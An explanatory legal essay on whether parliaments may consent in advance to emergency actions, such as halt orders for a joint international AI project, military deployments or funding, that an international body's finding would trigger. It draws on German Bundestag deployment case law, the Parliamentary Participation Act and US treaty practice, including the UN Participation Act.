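# Constitutional limits on committing in advance to emergency action triggered by an international body

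## What it means to authorize emergency action in advance

Advance authorization is consent that a parliament gives, before an emergency, to action that will be taken if one arises. States seek it when they join an arrangement in which an international body watches for some danger and the members promise to respond. The body may be able to establish within hours that an emergency exists. A national parliament that must debate and vote on the response may need weeks, and it may vote no. The members therefore agree on a trigger, the event or finding that sets the promised action in motion, and ask their parliaments to approve the action when they join. Whether a parliament may give such approval, and how specific the approval must be, depends on the country's constitutional law and the kind of action.

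The ordinary rules on treaties give a sense of how quickly parliaments work. In Britain the government must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, according to *Treaty*, a page in the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. If the House of Commons objects, the government must explain itself and wait another 21 days. Dutch rules give parliament thirty days, according to the *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands* (2012) from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and Centre for International Law. Either house, or a fifth of the members of one house, can demand an express vote in that time. If no one does, parliament is taken to have approved the treaty. Both countries allow exceptions for urgent cases. A British minister can ratify without laying the treaty before Parliament in exceptional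 circumstances. The Dutch government can let a treaty bind the country at once, but only with a reservation that the treaty will end if parliament later withholds approval. These procedures speed up the making of a treaty but don't settle who may act under it years later, once it is in force.

Other member states want a government to do more than promise to consult its parliament, because that promise leaves the government free not to act. The political scientists Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body, and they count credible commitment among its purposes. Advance consent is valuable to the other members because the parliament gives up its say before it knows the facts of the case, but this also makes it constitutionally suspect.

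In a joint AI project, several states would own, fund and govern the development of advanced AI together under a treaty. Designers of such a project want members to consent in advance to halt orders and funding triggers. A halt order is an instruction to stop training or running an AI system after a trigger occurs, and a funding trigger obliges members to pay in more money. If a member's constitution does not allow it to make these commitments in advance, its partners may find out only during the emergency.

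### Bound, empowered, funded

Discussions of emergency commitments often conflate three questions that have separate answers: whether the promise binds the state under international law, whether national officials have the legal power to carry it out, and whether the government may spend the money the action costs.

International law determines whether the promise binds, and it mostly disregards national law. Under Articles 26 and 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds its parties, and no party may cite its internal law to excuse a failure to perform. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule on the power to make treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report, that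 American courts and the executive branch generally regard it as reflecting customary law on many matters.

Officials get their power from national law. A regulator who wants to close a plant needs a rule that allows it, and a treaty may or may not count as such a rule. Spending public money usually also requires an appropriation, a law that permits spending for a stated purpose. Mulligan cites a 1925 federal court decision that called treaties requiring payment the supreme law of the land, but "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury."

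An international judgment can bind a country without being enforceable in its own courts, as an American dispute over consular rights shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their right to have their consulate notified of their detention. It required a review of their convictions regardless of state procedural rules. President George W. Bush announced in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A Texas court refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Nobody in the case disputed that the judgment bound the United States, but Congress had passed no law to implement it, and neither the judgment nor the President's memorandum could override Texas law.

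The justices relied partly on the wording of the commitment, in which members of the United Nations "undertake" to comply with the court's decisions. They read that verb as a promise of future action by the political branches, not as an instruction to judges. The case is a warning for anyone drafting an emergency commitment, because the President wanted to obey an international decision and still could not make Texas do so without Congress.

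### How a treaty gets force at home

Most modern treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them by formally declaring its consent. Signing alone is usually not enough. The US President may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the Senate agree, and the Senate can attach conditions that the President must accept to ratify it. Presidents also conclude many executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without a Senate vote. The effect of a treaty or executive agreement within a country depends on that country's legal system.

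Some legal systems apply treaties directly as domestic law, and the Netherlands goes further than most of them, according to the constitutional articles in the compilation by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and Centre for International Law. Once the government has published them, treaty provisions and resolutions of international institutions bind everyone if their content is capable of doing so, and they override conflicting Dutch statutes. A treaty may confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on an international institution. If the treaty conflicts with the constitution, both houses of parliament can still approve it by two thirds of the votes cast, and the courts may not review its constitutionality afterwards. The Dutch parliament can therefore consent once, in broad terms, and a later decision by the international body can bind people in the Netherlands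 without a further vote.

Britain belongs to the other group, the dualist countries. According to the UK Parliament's *Ministerial statement relating to a bill implementing the treaty (House of Commons)*, treaties form no integral part of domestic law there. Any treaty that requires a change in the law therefore needs an implementing statute, which gives officials the power to carry out the obligation. The British foreign ministry's practice is to have the statute in place before ratification, though it does not always manage this. A briefing paper from CITP, a British research center on trade policy, says people often cite this separation to justify the lack of a parliamentary vote on treaties themselves, since Parliament votes on the statute.

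The United States mixes the two approaches. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts apply only self-executing provisions, which take effect as federal law on ratification. Courts will not apply non-self-executing provisions until Congress passes a law to give them effect. Whether a provision is self-executing depends on the treaty's text and on how the Senate understood it when giving its consent.

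Some promises probably cannot be self-executing, however diplomats word them. According to Mulligan, many courts and commentators agree that a treaty needs legislation if it calls for a power that the Constitution gives to Congress alone, although the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point. Lower courts have treated spending as such a power and have suggested that imposing criminal penalties and taxes are too. An emergency commitment is likely to involve at least one of these.

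No court has settled whether Congress must pass a law that a treaty requires. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives could not refuse funds for the Jay Treaty with Britain, because the treaty had pledged the nation's good faith. James Madison, then a member of the House, disagreed, arguing that a House obliged to carry out every treaty could not exercise its own judgment. If Congress does nothing, the United States may be in breach of its obligations to its treaty partners, but they cannot compel a vote.

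*International Law in National Legal Systems*, a study of 101 countries between 1815 and 2013, found that national systems have become more likely to give treaties direct effect, and have also steadily widened the range of treaties that need legislative approval before ratification. This may mean that parliaments now exercise their control earlier, when the country joins a treaty. If so, the approval vote now matters more, since a parliament may not get another chance to decide what it left open.

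### Four kinds of promised action

How much national law must provide depends on what the state has promised to do. The least demanding promise is to let an international body stop work in a facility the body itself runs. The body instructs its own staff, and no citizen or official of a member state receives an order. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, the legal scholar Curtis Bradley and the political scientist Judith Kelley (2008) observe that states face fewer domestic restraints when they let a body carry out programs than when they give it other kinds of authority, and that running programs creates no binding rules. They had in mind agencies such as the World Bank that spend money on agreed projects. Stopping a body's own equipment is a different activity, but the same point seems to apply, so there is reason to expect little constitutional trouble.

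Ordering private firms to stop is much harder. An official needs the legal power to issue the order, and there must be a penalty for disobeying it. In the United States, this almost certainly requires a statute. In the Netherlands, the international body's own resolution might provide part of the legal basis, if its content is suited to binding private parties.

Parliament's control of the budget limits a promise to pay. The payment needs an appropriation, and some constitutions also limit how far a parliament may commit future money. In German constitutional law, for example, the principle of overall budgetary responsibility requires the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, to keep control of fundamental decisions on revenue and spending.

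Germany again has a strict rule for armed force. Under the parliamentary reservation, the Bundestag must approve each armed deployment, normally beforehand, even when the NATO treaty's mutual defense clause applies. *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, concludes that the Bundestag could in theory refuse to send troops to an ally's aid, but that a refusal would probably conflict with Germany's obligations under the treaty.

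### From a political promise to a transfer of power

Advance consent comes in several strengths, and each gives a different set of answers on whether the state is bound, empowered and funded.

| Form of consent | Does it bind the state abroad? | May officials act at home? | May the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political promise | No | Only under powers they already have | Only from existing appropriations |
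| Treaty without a statute | Yes | Only where treaties have direct effect | Generally not without an appropriation |
| Treaty plus a standing statute with a defined trigger | Yes | Yes, once the trigger occurs | Only if the statute or a budget law covers the cost |
| Transfer of decision power to the international body | Yes, through the body's binding decisions | Yes, where those decisions have direct effect | Depends on national budget law |

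A political promise is quick to make because it changes nothing in law, so it cannot give an official any new power. But it can still matter. British governments, for example, sign memorandums of understanding that contain significant financial commitments, and the UK Parliament notes that governments have no duty even to notify Parliament about them.

American lawyers call one kind of standing statute contingent legislation. It is complete in itself but takes effect only when a stated fact is found to exist. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a commentary on the US constitution, describes an early example. After restrictions on British shipping had lapsed, Congress provided that they would revive if the President found and proclaimed that France had stopped violating American neutral commerce. The Supreme Court saw no objection, because Congress had made the rule and the President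 only had to establish whether the condition had been met.

Most emergencies are harder to recognize than that. When the finding requires judgment, the person who makes it is also making a decision, which raises the non-delegation doctrine, the US rule against Congress handing its lawmaking power to others. The test is whether the statute contains an intelligible principle to guide whoever exercises the delegated power.

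At the far end of the range, states let the international body decide. Bradley and Kelley distinguish this from a commitment, in which states promise to behave in a certain way but grant no one any authority. A body has the least power if it can only advise, more if its decisions bind states, and more still if those decisions also take effect in domestic law, because national institutions can then enforce them.

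How much of the decision a parliament gives away also depends on how precisely the trigger is defined. The UN Security Council can act once it finds a "threat to the peace," a phrase so broad that the finding is largely the Council's choice. A numerical trigger leaves much less discretion. If a standing statute has a vague trigger and an international body decides when it has been met, the parliament has transferred much of the decision to that body, even if the statute isn't called a transfer of power.

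A parliament can consent in advance but keep a recall right, the power to end an action that the government has already begun. The Dutch rule on urgent treaties applies a similar idea to the treaty itself, letting the government act first and parliament undo the result. A recall right is more useful when the action can be reversed. For example, a closed plant can reopen, but it may be impossible to recover money already spent.

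Even without a recall right, the US Congress keeps some of this control because a later federal statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. The Supreme Court reiterated this rule in the consular case. The treaty would still bind the United States under international law.

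## Germany: the Bundestag's approval of armed deployments

Germany assigns soldiers to multinational units that NATO or the European Union may want to send abroad within days, and some of these units cannot work without them. The German government can't guarantee that its soldiers will go, because the parliamentary reservation gives the Bundestag a vote on each armed deployment. Some politicians and defence experts have therefore asked whether the Bundestag could give one general approval for such a unit's missions before it knows what they will be, and keep only the right to recall the soldiers. The Federal Constitutional Court has never ruled on this kind of advance approval, called a stock resolution, but its judgments on other disputes suggest that it would allow one only within narrow limits, if at all.

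### A rule the judges derived

The parliamentary reservation does not appear in any article of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court established it on 12 July 1994 in a case about three missions that the government had begun on its own authority. According to Blätter's *Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Einsatz der Bundeswehr* (1994), the missions were the naval embargo against Serbia, surveillance flights over the former Yugoslavia and the UN operation in Somalia. The Social Democrats in the Bundestag challenged all three, and the Free Democrats (FDP), who had ministers in the cabinet, challenged the flights. The court's headnotes, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*, treat such missions as compatible with the Basic Law but require the government to obtain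 the Bundestag's "constitutive approval", in principle before the soldiers leave. "Constitutive" means that the deployment is unlawful without the approval.

The judges inferred the requirement for Bundestag approval from the constitution's defence provisions taken together and from German constitutional tradition since 1918. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) sets out their reasoning most fully. The Basic Law expressly lets the Bundestag determine that the country is in a state of defence or tension, and the court generalized from this that decisions on war and peace belong to the people's representatives. It called the armed forces a "parliamentary army," which the constitution does not leave to the executive alone. The Bundestag can refuse a deployment, but it cannot order one that the government does not want.

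Few states declare war any more, and countries now become involved in armed conflicts gradually. For this reason, the Federal Constitutional Court (2003) concluded that parliament must in principle have a say whenever German forces take part in an armed operation.

The Federal Constitutional Court requires a separate Bundestag vote for each armed deployment, even though the Bundestag approved the NATO treaty. The government could argue that this approval was already consent, and one of the 1994 headnotes seems to support that argument. Under that headnote, the legislature's approval of membership in a collective security system also covers placing soldiers in the system's integrated units and sending them on operations under its command, as far as the founding treaty foresaw this. The court reconciles the two positions by distinguishing whether Germany may take part in an alliance's operations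 from who in Germany decides that it will. The article of the Basic Law on joining such systems permits participation but doesn't name the institution that decides on a particular mission.

In its 2008 judgment, the court added a practical reason for requiring a vote on each deployment, which is that the vote compensates for the influence the Bundestag loses after it approves a treaty. When the Bundestag approves a treaty, it approves what the court calls an integration programme, and the government may then develop the alliance within that programme without another vote. NATO's tasks changed a great deal after the Cold War with no new treaty for parliament to approve. Only the government sits in NATO's councils, it knows more than members of parliament do, and the Bundestag can hardly depart from what the allies have agreed without damaging the alliance and Germany's position in it. IALANA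 (2015), an association of lawyers who oppose nuclear weapons, objected to the court giving the government this freedom at all. It argued that by accepting NATO's global range without a new statute, the 1994 judgment had prevented a debate in the Bundestag and among the public.

The more a treaty leaves open, the more the Federal Constitutional Court expects the Bundestag to decide when a deployment is proposed. If the Bundestag approved the treaty in broad terms when Germany joined, that breadth therefore weighs against treating the approval as advance authorization.

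Under the Basic Law, a single vote can authorize all deployments in one case, when a foreign force attacks German territory or is about to. The Bundestag then declares a state of defence with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, that declaration also authorizes deployments at home and abroad without further consent. But parliament itself finds that the emergency exists, so an international body's finding would not have the same effect.

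### The Parliamentary Participation Act

The 1994 judgment left the details to the legislature, which took almost eleven years to work them out. The Parliamentary Participation Act, published in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2005), came into force in March 2005.

Under section 2, a deployment is an armed operation in which soldiers are involved or are expected to be. Preparation and planning don't count. Neither does humanitarian aid in which soldiers carry weapons only to defend themselves, unless they are likely to be drawn into an armed operation. The legislature cannot narrow the parliamentary reservation by changing this definition, because the court treats "deployment of armed forces" as a constitutional term that an ordinary statute cannot bindingly define.

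The government's request must describe the mission, its area, its legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration, and the expected costs and financing. The government would find it difficult to supply most of these details for an emergency that had not yet happened. The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but cannot amend it.

For minor deployments, section 4 offers a simplified procedure. A deployment is minor if it involves few soldiers, is recognizably of little importance and does not amount to participation in a war. Typical examples are a reconnaissance team armed only for self-defence, or an exchange officer serving with an allied force. The government circulates its request with reasons, and the request counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members demand a debate within seven days. The justification given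 in the Bundestag's explanatory memorandum is that parliament stays fully informed and can take over the decision at any time. The government can use the same procedure to extend a mission without changing it. If it makes an ordinary request for an extension instead, the existing mission stays lawful for two sitting days after members receive the request, so that soldiers don't have to leave because a vote comes late.

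Under Section 5, the government may begin a deployment without prior approval if there is imminent danger and the deployment cannot wait. It may do the same to rescue people whose lives a public debate would endanger. It must inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the deployment, request approval without delay, and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses.

Section 8 of the Act allows the Bundestag to revoke its approval of any deployment. The memorandum describes this recall right as a clarification of the comprehensive parliamentary reservation. Under the Act, the recall right supplements prior approval, but supporters of stock resolutions would like it to replace much of the control that prior approval now provides.

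### The AWACS flights over Turkey

The 2008 judgment arose from a deployment that NATO had decided on, by a unit in which German soldiers were already serving. In early 2003 a coalition led by the United States was about to invade Iraq, and Iraq threatened to attack every American ally in the region. On 10 February Turkey asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which members may invoke if they feel threatened but which none had used before. On 19 February NATO's Defence Planning Committee, in which the German government took part, authorized the stationing of AWACS aircraft and Patriot air defence missiles in Turkey. AWACS planes carry powerful radar and can direct fighter aircraft, but they are unarmed. About a third of the crews were German.

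Two planes moved from their base at Geilenkirchen in Germany to Konya in Turkey on 26 February, and two more followed in March. The FDP, now in opposition, wrote to Chancellor Gerhard Schröder that the government needed the Bundestag's approval. Schröder told the Bundestag on 19 March that the planes were making routine flights with a strictly defensive task. The invasion began early the next morning. New rules of engagement came into force the same day, allowing NATO forces over Turkey to attack any aircraft with recognizably hostile intent.

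The FDP then moved that the Bundestag call on the government to request parliamentary approval. The motion failed on 20 March by 274 votes to 303, with six abstentions. Two days later the FDP group asked the constitutional court for a temporary injunction that would allow German crew members to stay in the planes only if the Bundestag agreed.

The Federal Constitutional Court refused the injunction on 25 March. It did not think the FDP's case hopeless, and it acknowledged that involving soldiers in armed operations without approval would seriously infringe parliament's rights. If the court wrongly refused the injunction, the Bundestag would lose its say over this operation, but if it wrongly granted one, the government would have to seek an uncertain vote in the middle of a crisis or withdraw crew members whom NATO needed. The standard for injunctions is particularly strict when foreign policy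 is involved, and the court, which gave special weight to Germany's reliability as a partner, could not find that parliament's rights clearly weighed more.

The flights continued until 17 April, and all 105 had Germans on board. Iraqi forces never entered Turkish airspace, and the planes never directed fighters in combat.

Five years later the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights from the first day of the flights. The Bundestag must approve a deployment once there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in fighting. A theoretical possibility is not enough, because one exists almost wherever soldiers operate. There must be tangible evidence that the mission could lead to the use of force, and involvement must also be close at hand. The court considered the second condition met if the mission's plans and powers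 meant that fighting would follow more or less automatically, depending only on chance events.

This reasoning is especially relevant to commitments that take effect when a later event triggers them. The crews over Turkey were already passing information through an integrated system. If Iraq had attacked, they would have helped to direct the defence at once, and nobody in Berlin would have had time to reconsider. The court held that parliament must vote before such procedures become practically irreversible. It required a vote even though the planes were unarmed and the mission was a defensive one that the government described as alliance routine.

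The judges accepted that the government largely decides Germany's policy in NATO. But because an alliance develops a political momentum of its own, they thought it all the more important that parliament decide whether German soldiers take part in a specific operation. Earlier decisions or accomplished facts must not settle the question before the Bundestag votes. The court added that a vote before deployment harms Germany's ability to form alliances less than a later withdrawal would.

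In 2003 the government argued that the Bundestag had in effect approved the flights by voting down the FDP's motion. The FDP replied that parliament could not waive its right. In 2008 the court found a violation despite the vote, and in 2015 it said explicitly that neither a constitutional body nor the legislature can dispose of the rights the Basic Law gives that body. A Bundestag majority therefore can't remove the constitutional requirement, even if it is content to let the government act.

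Germany's allies kept the German crews for as long as they needed them, because the court would not interrupt an operation already under way. But the government had broken the constitution by supplying the crews, and in a similar case it could no longer argue that the law was unclear.

### Urgent action and the Libyan evacuation

A government that can act first and consult afterwards may not need advance authorization. The court examined the limits of this power in a case about a rescue in Libya. In February 2011, as the country descended into civil war, German military planes collected 132 people, 22 of them German, from the desert town of Nafurah and flew them to Crete. *Das Pegasusurteil* (2015), an information paper from the German soldiers' association (DBwV), reports that the two transport planes carried 20 paratroopers and military police in addition to their crews, with weapons that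 included machine guns and assault rifles. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before. The soldiers met no resistance, and the government never asked the Bundestag for approval, even afterwards.

The Greens' parliamentary group sued. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) rejected the government's argument that the Libya mission had been a humanitarian service and not an armed deployment. The parliamentary reservation applies to every armed deployment abroad, however small, whether Germany acts with allies or alone. The purpose of the mission does not matter if the soldiers can concretely expect to become involved in fighting, as they could in Libya then.

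Even so, the Greens lost, because the evacuation was over before the Bundestag could have voted. In imminent danger the government may order a deployment by itself, and its order is fully valid from the start. If the Bundestag later refuses approval, the government must withdraw the soldiers, but the refusal doesn't make what they have already done illegal. A vote after the evacuation could therefore no longer have influenced it, so the government did not have to seek one. It only had to inform all members of the Bundestag promptly and in detail, normally in writing. Many legal scholars had thought that a vote was still necessary in such cases, though it would not be binding.

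The court set strict limits on this emergency power. It fully reviews whether danger was imminent, based on what the government knew when it acted, without deferring to the government on that question. The government assesses whether an urgent deployment is politically and militarily sensible. The power covers one concrete case at a time and is subordinate to the Bundestag's right to decide. The judges warned that the emergency exception could otherwise become a general power to act alone.

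A short operation can thus end before the Bundestag can vote on it or recall the troops. Parliament can then only question the government or vote it out of office.

### Could the Bundestag approve a rapid-reaction force in advance?

In 2002 NATO decided to create the NATO Response Force, to which members would contribute troops in rotation. The force was supposed to deploy anywhere in the world within 5 to 30 days of a unanimous decision by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body. The most detailed German proposal for approving such deployments in advance is in *Implikationen der NATO Response Force für die Parlamentsbeteiligung* (Eitelhuber 2004), a study for the research institute SWP. The study appeared a year before the Parliamentary Participation Act came into force.

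Eitelhuber was mainly concerned with whether allies could count on the German contribution. Germany supplied capabilities that allies could not easily replace, such as suppressing air defences, and losing one key capability could stop a whole operation. Germany had marked its contributions to the first two rotations as subject to parliamentary approval. No other country had done so, although other parliaments, such as the Dutch, also had to agree. The Bundestag usually began its procedure only after NATO had decided. By then a refusal would have blocked the force and damaged trust in Germany, so members of the Bundestag already had little freedom to refuse.

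Eitelhuber thought the government could not rely on the exception for imminent danger. Because the force was created to deal with emergencies, the government would be using the exception every time, contrary to what the court seemed to have intended. The exception also wouldn't cover troops sent as a show of force to support diplomacy, when speed is politically useful but waiting poses no military danger. The defence minister, Peter Struck, had suggested that a small committee of the Bundestag decide, but dropped the idea after fierce opposition within the governing coalition. Eitelhuber saw little gain in it anyway, since a committee could also refuse.

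The study instead proposed a statute that would let the government give binding consent in the North Atlantic Council to missions within the force's agreed tasks. The government would have to inform the Bundestag immediately, and the Bundestag would have the right to recall the troops. To prevent misuse, a request for recall would need the support of many members. The same model could apply to later military integration projects, with the Bundestag authorizing deployments when it approved each project.

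Eitelhuber had a respectable legal argument. In 1994 the court had suggested that parliament's involvement might vary with how closely a treaty-based programme of military integration already prescribed the kind of deployment, and few organizations regulate military cooperation as closely as NATO. The German parliament had also approved membership, so decisions by NATO's bodies had some democratic legitimacy of their own. The argument's weak point was the force's status. The heads of state and government had agreed on its design within the framework of the NATO treaty, but Eitelhuber conceded that the plan was not clearly a treaty that parliament could ratify.

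The proposed safeguard, the Bundestag's right of recall, is weaker than it looks, as Eitelhuber acknowledges. Withdrawing mid-operation could lead to the deaths of allied soldiers, and the vote would look like a vote of no confidence in the government. Eitelhuber therefore expected the Bundestag hardly ever to use the right. If that is correct, such a statute would in practice hand over most of the decision, whatever formal rights parliament kept.

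*Parlamentarischer „Rückholvorbehalt“ und parlamentarisches Rückholrecht bei Auslandseinsätzen der Bundeswehr* (2018), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), reaches the opposite conclusion from Eitelhuber. It advises that both the Act and the constitution rule out a system in which the government generally sends forces abroad without a mandate and parliament can only recall them. Because the court's rule has constitutional rank, an ordinary statute could not introduce stock resolutions or a similarly fundamental change. The service prepares such papers as non-binding advice for individual members, and each carries a notice that it does not represent the view of the Bundestag. The paper is only two pages long and does not discuss the 1994 passage on which Eitelhuber relied.

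Still, the later judgments support the research service's view. In 2008 the court wrote that the Bundestag must approve every deployment without exception, and that this decision concerns the concrete deployment and is separate from approval of the treaty. In 2015 it stated that a constitutional body cannot dispose of its own rights, a principle that is even harder to reconcile with a standing authorization. The legislature has some freedom to vary the form of parliamentary participation with the occasion, and it can probably simplify the procedure considerably, as section 4 of the Act already does by treating silence as consent. Unlike members approving a standing authorization, however, members who stay silent under section 4 know which soldiers are going where.

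The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) also barred the Bundestag from transferring decisions on armed deployments to the European Union. The court was ruling on challenges to Germany's approval of the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU. A Bundestag commission later summarized the ruling as making parliament's right to approve deployments non-transferable and not open to European integration. Joint staffs and joint forces remain possible, as long as the Bundestag decides on each deployment.

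The Bundestag can still vote early. If a crisis is already visible and the government can state the area, purpose and size of a mission, a vote some weeks before the soldiers are needed meets the court's requirement of prior approval. A mandate that took effect only on a specified event in that crisis would probably be acceptable too, although the court has not considered one. Voting early becomes a problem when nobody can yet say whom the soldiers might fight or where.

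Changing the constitution is the more plausible way to obtain a standing authorization. Hungary amended its constitution in December 2003 to let the government approve any deployment of Hungarian forces based on a joint NATO decision, Eitelhuber reports. Before then, deployments needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, which a Hungarian official said took at least three weeks, and Hungary contributed nothing to the first rotations of the Response Force.

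### How fast and how reliable is the vote?

The case for advance authorization depends partly on whether the ordinary vote is too slow or too uncertain. In 2014 the Bundestag set up a commission to examine how to preserve parliament's rights under closer military integration. It is usually called the Rühe Commission after its chairman, former defence minister Volker Rühe. Its findings are in the Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015).

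As of 2015, the government had made 138 requests since the 1994 judgment, and the Bundestag had refused none. Of the 96 requests it had debated under the Participation Act, the Bundestag dealt with 93 within two sitting weeks and 21 within one. It decided some in a single sitting. The requests that took longer were mainly extensions of the mission in Afghanistan, which were not urgent. The government often needed much longer to draft a mandate than parliament needed to approve it. Later that year, the government decided on 1 December to join the military campaign against the terrorist group ISIL, and the Bundestag decided on 4 December, according to dates in a case before the Federal Constitutional Court (2019).

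Sitting weeks are not always consecutive, though. Of 100 procedures, 56 took no more than 16 days from the day the government sent its request, and 92 took no more than 30. Many of these requests weren't urgent, so the figures don't show how fast parliament could act. But a two-week procedure would be slow for a force that must move within five days. In an example Eitelhuber gives from before the Act, German soldiers reached Macedonia after their NATO partners had carried out much of the task. For the remaining urgent cases, the commission relied on the government's power to act in imminent danger.

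The perfect approval record shows that the Bundestag supports the missions governments choose to propose, but not how many missions governments decided against proposing. A later tally, the Bundestag's *Bundeswehreinsatz im Ausland im BT* (2018), counts 188 requests up to July 2018 and 187 approvals. The remaining request went to committee and never came to a final vote. Nearly three quarters of the requests were to continue existing missions. A German government normally has a majority in parliament, and it is unlikely to request a deployment that it expects parliament to reject. The chancellor can also combine the request with a vote of confidence.

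Allies had nonetheless told the Bundestag's commission that they doubted Germany's reliability. The commission traced these doubts mainly to two episodes in 2011. Germany at first stayed out of the AWACS mission in Afghanistan, and it withdrew its AWACS crews when it declined to take part in NATO's operation in Libya. The government made both decisions. A stock resolution would not have prevented either, because it allows the government to act but does not oblige it to. To be certain of Germany's participation, allies would also need a binding commitment from the government, and the commission knew of no NATO or EU member prepared to make one under international law.

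The commission therefore proposed modest changes, and the Bundestag would still have to approve each armed operation. The government would report every year on the multinational units that depend on German contributions, so that members of parliament would understand how a refusal would affect the allies. Soldiers working in permanent international headquarters would not need approval unless they were in an area of armed conflict or operated weapons used there. The law would presume that certain training, medical and supply missions did not involve soldiers in armed operations. The commission also encouraged the government to write mandates that were more flexible about troop numbers, area and capabilities. It wanted to revive the simplified procedure, which the Bundestag had used only four times under the Act and not at all since 2006. Opposition groups disliked having their silence count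 as agreement, so the commission suggested letting them accept the procedure while recording that they did not support the mission.

A 2016 bill took up most of these recommendations, according to Sauer, a legal scholar who gave the Bundestag an expert opinion on it. The Bundestag never passed the bill, and the 2005 Act still applies.

### Missions that depend on events abroad

In 2026 the government sent ships towards the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, before it had any mandate for a mission there. The Participation Act lets it prepare for a deployment without the Bundestag's approval, and this can include sending a ship towards a possible mission. Approval would be required once the ship's orders and surroundings gave a concrete expectation of fighting, even if nobody had yet fired. Positioning ships early saves time without any advance authorization, but it also puts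 some pressure on the Bundestag, whose members must consider how allies would react if the ships turned back. The court warned in 2008 against presenting parliament with a fait accompli of this kind.

Germany's part in IRINI, an EU naval mission that monitors the arms embargo on Libya, raised the reverse problem in the same year. Germany had to adapt its mandate after a Security Council resolution expired. A request to the Bundestag must state the mission's legal basis, so a change at the United Nations can affect what German sailors may do even if German policy has not changed. A standing authorization tied to an international decision would be vulnerable to the same kind of change.

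Under the "triple lock" in Irish law, the country may send more than twelve armed soldiers on an overseas peace mission only with a UN mandate, a government decision and the approval of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. The UN mandate doesn't replace the vote in the Dáil, so it cannot trigger a deployment by itself. A mandate can also be impossible to obtain, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto it. In March 2025 the Irish government approved the outline of a bill that would remove the UN condition and let the government send up to 50 soldiers without a vote in the Dáil.

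## The United States: forces promised to the Security Council

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the President commander in chief. In 1945 Congress passed a law allowing it to approve a fixed set of American forces in advance, which the UN Security Council could then call on without another vote in Congress. No such force ever existed, because the major powers could not agree on its terms. Presidents have since sent troops to carry out Security Council resolutions, often without asking Congress. American presidents usually act first, and Congress then has to find a way to stop them, whereas the German government normally needs the Bundestag's approval beforehand.

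### Article X and the Lodge reservation

In 1919, Americans first argued at length about promising force in advance when they debated the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant of the League of Nations. Under Article X of the Covenant, members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression, and the League's Council would advise them on how to do it. Members could hardly have kept this promise without troops, although Article X did not mention them.

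According to Teaching American History's *Opposing the League of Nations*, Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to contain Germany through a European balance of power with American involvement, and proposed approving the treaty with fourteen reservations. The reservation on Article X, which appears in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021), denied that the United States had any obligation to defend other countries, or to use its forces under any article of the treaty, unless Congress decided to do so "in any particular case." Lodge thus wanted the legislature to decide separately on each use of force, as the German court would require 75 years later.

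President Woodrow Wilson thought the reservation unnecessary and harmful. He told the senators that the Council could only give advice, and that the United States could block that advice because it had to be unanimous. Congress would remain free to judge what Article X required. Wilson called the obligation moral rather than legal, but added that a moral obligation was more binding. Lodge's supporters could reasonably question this promise, since either Congress was free to refuse and the reservation only said so openly, or Wilson had promised something that only Congress could deliver.

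Wilson urged Democrats to vote against the treaty with the reservations attached. In March 1920 it fell seven votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed, and the United States never joined the League.

### How section 6 was meant to work

The founders of the United Nations wanted a Security Council that could do more than advise. Article 42 of the UN Charter lets it take military action, and under Article 43 members undertake to provide forces when it calls for them. But members owe these forces only under special agreements, which each state must ratify by its own constitutional processes. Joining the UN therefore did not yet commit a country to provide any soldiers, so the Senate could approve the Charter in 1945 and leave Lodge's question for later.

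Congress answered it that December in section 6 of the UN Participation Act, the implementing statute for American membership. Justia's copy of the provision sets out this procedure:

1. The President negotiates an agreement with the Security Council. It must give the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and any facilities or other assistance, such as rights of passage.
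2. Congress approves the agreement by an act or joint resolution. A simple majority in each house is therefore enough.
3. The Security Council decides on military action under Article 42 and calls for the forces.
4. The President supplies them, and "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to do so.

The section ends with the provision that nothing in it authorizes the President to give the Council any forces or assistance beyond those in the agreement (PolicyRisk, *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). If Congress had approved two divisions and a fleet of bombers, the Council could not have obtained a third division without a new vote. Congress later added a small exception that lets the President lend the UN up to 1,000 military personnel for noncombatant work, such as observing a ceasefire.

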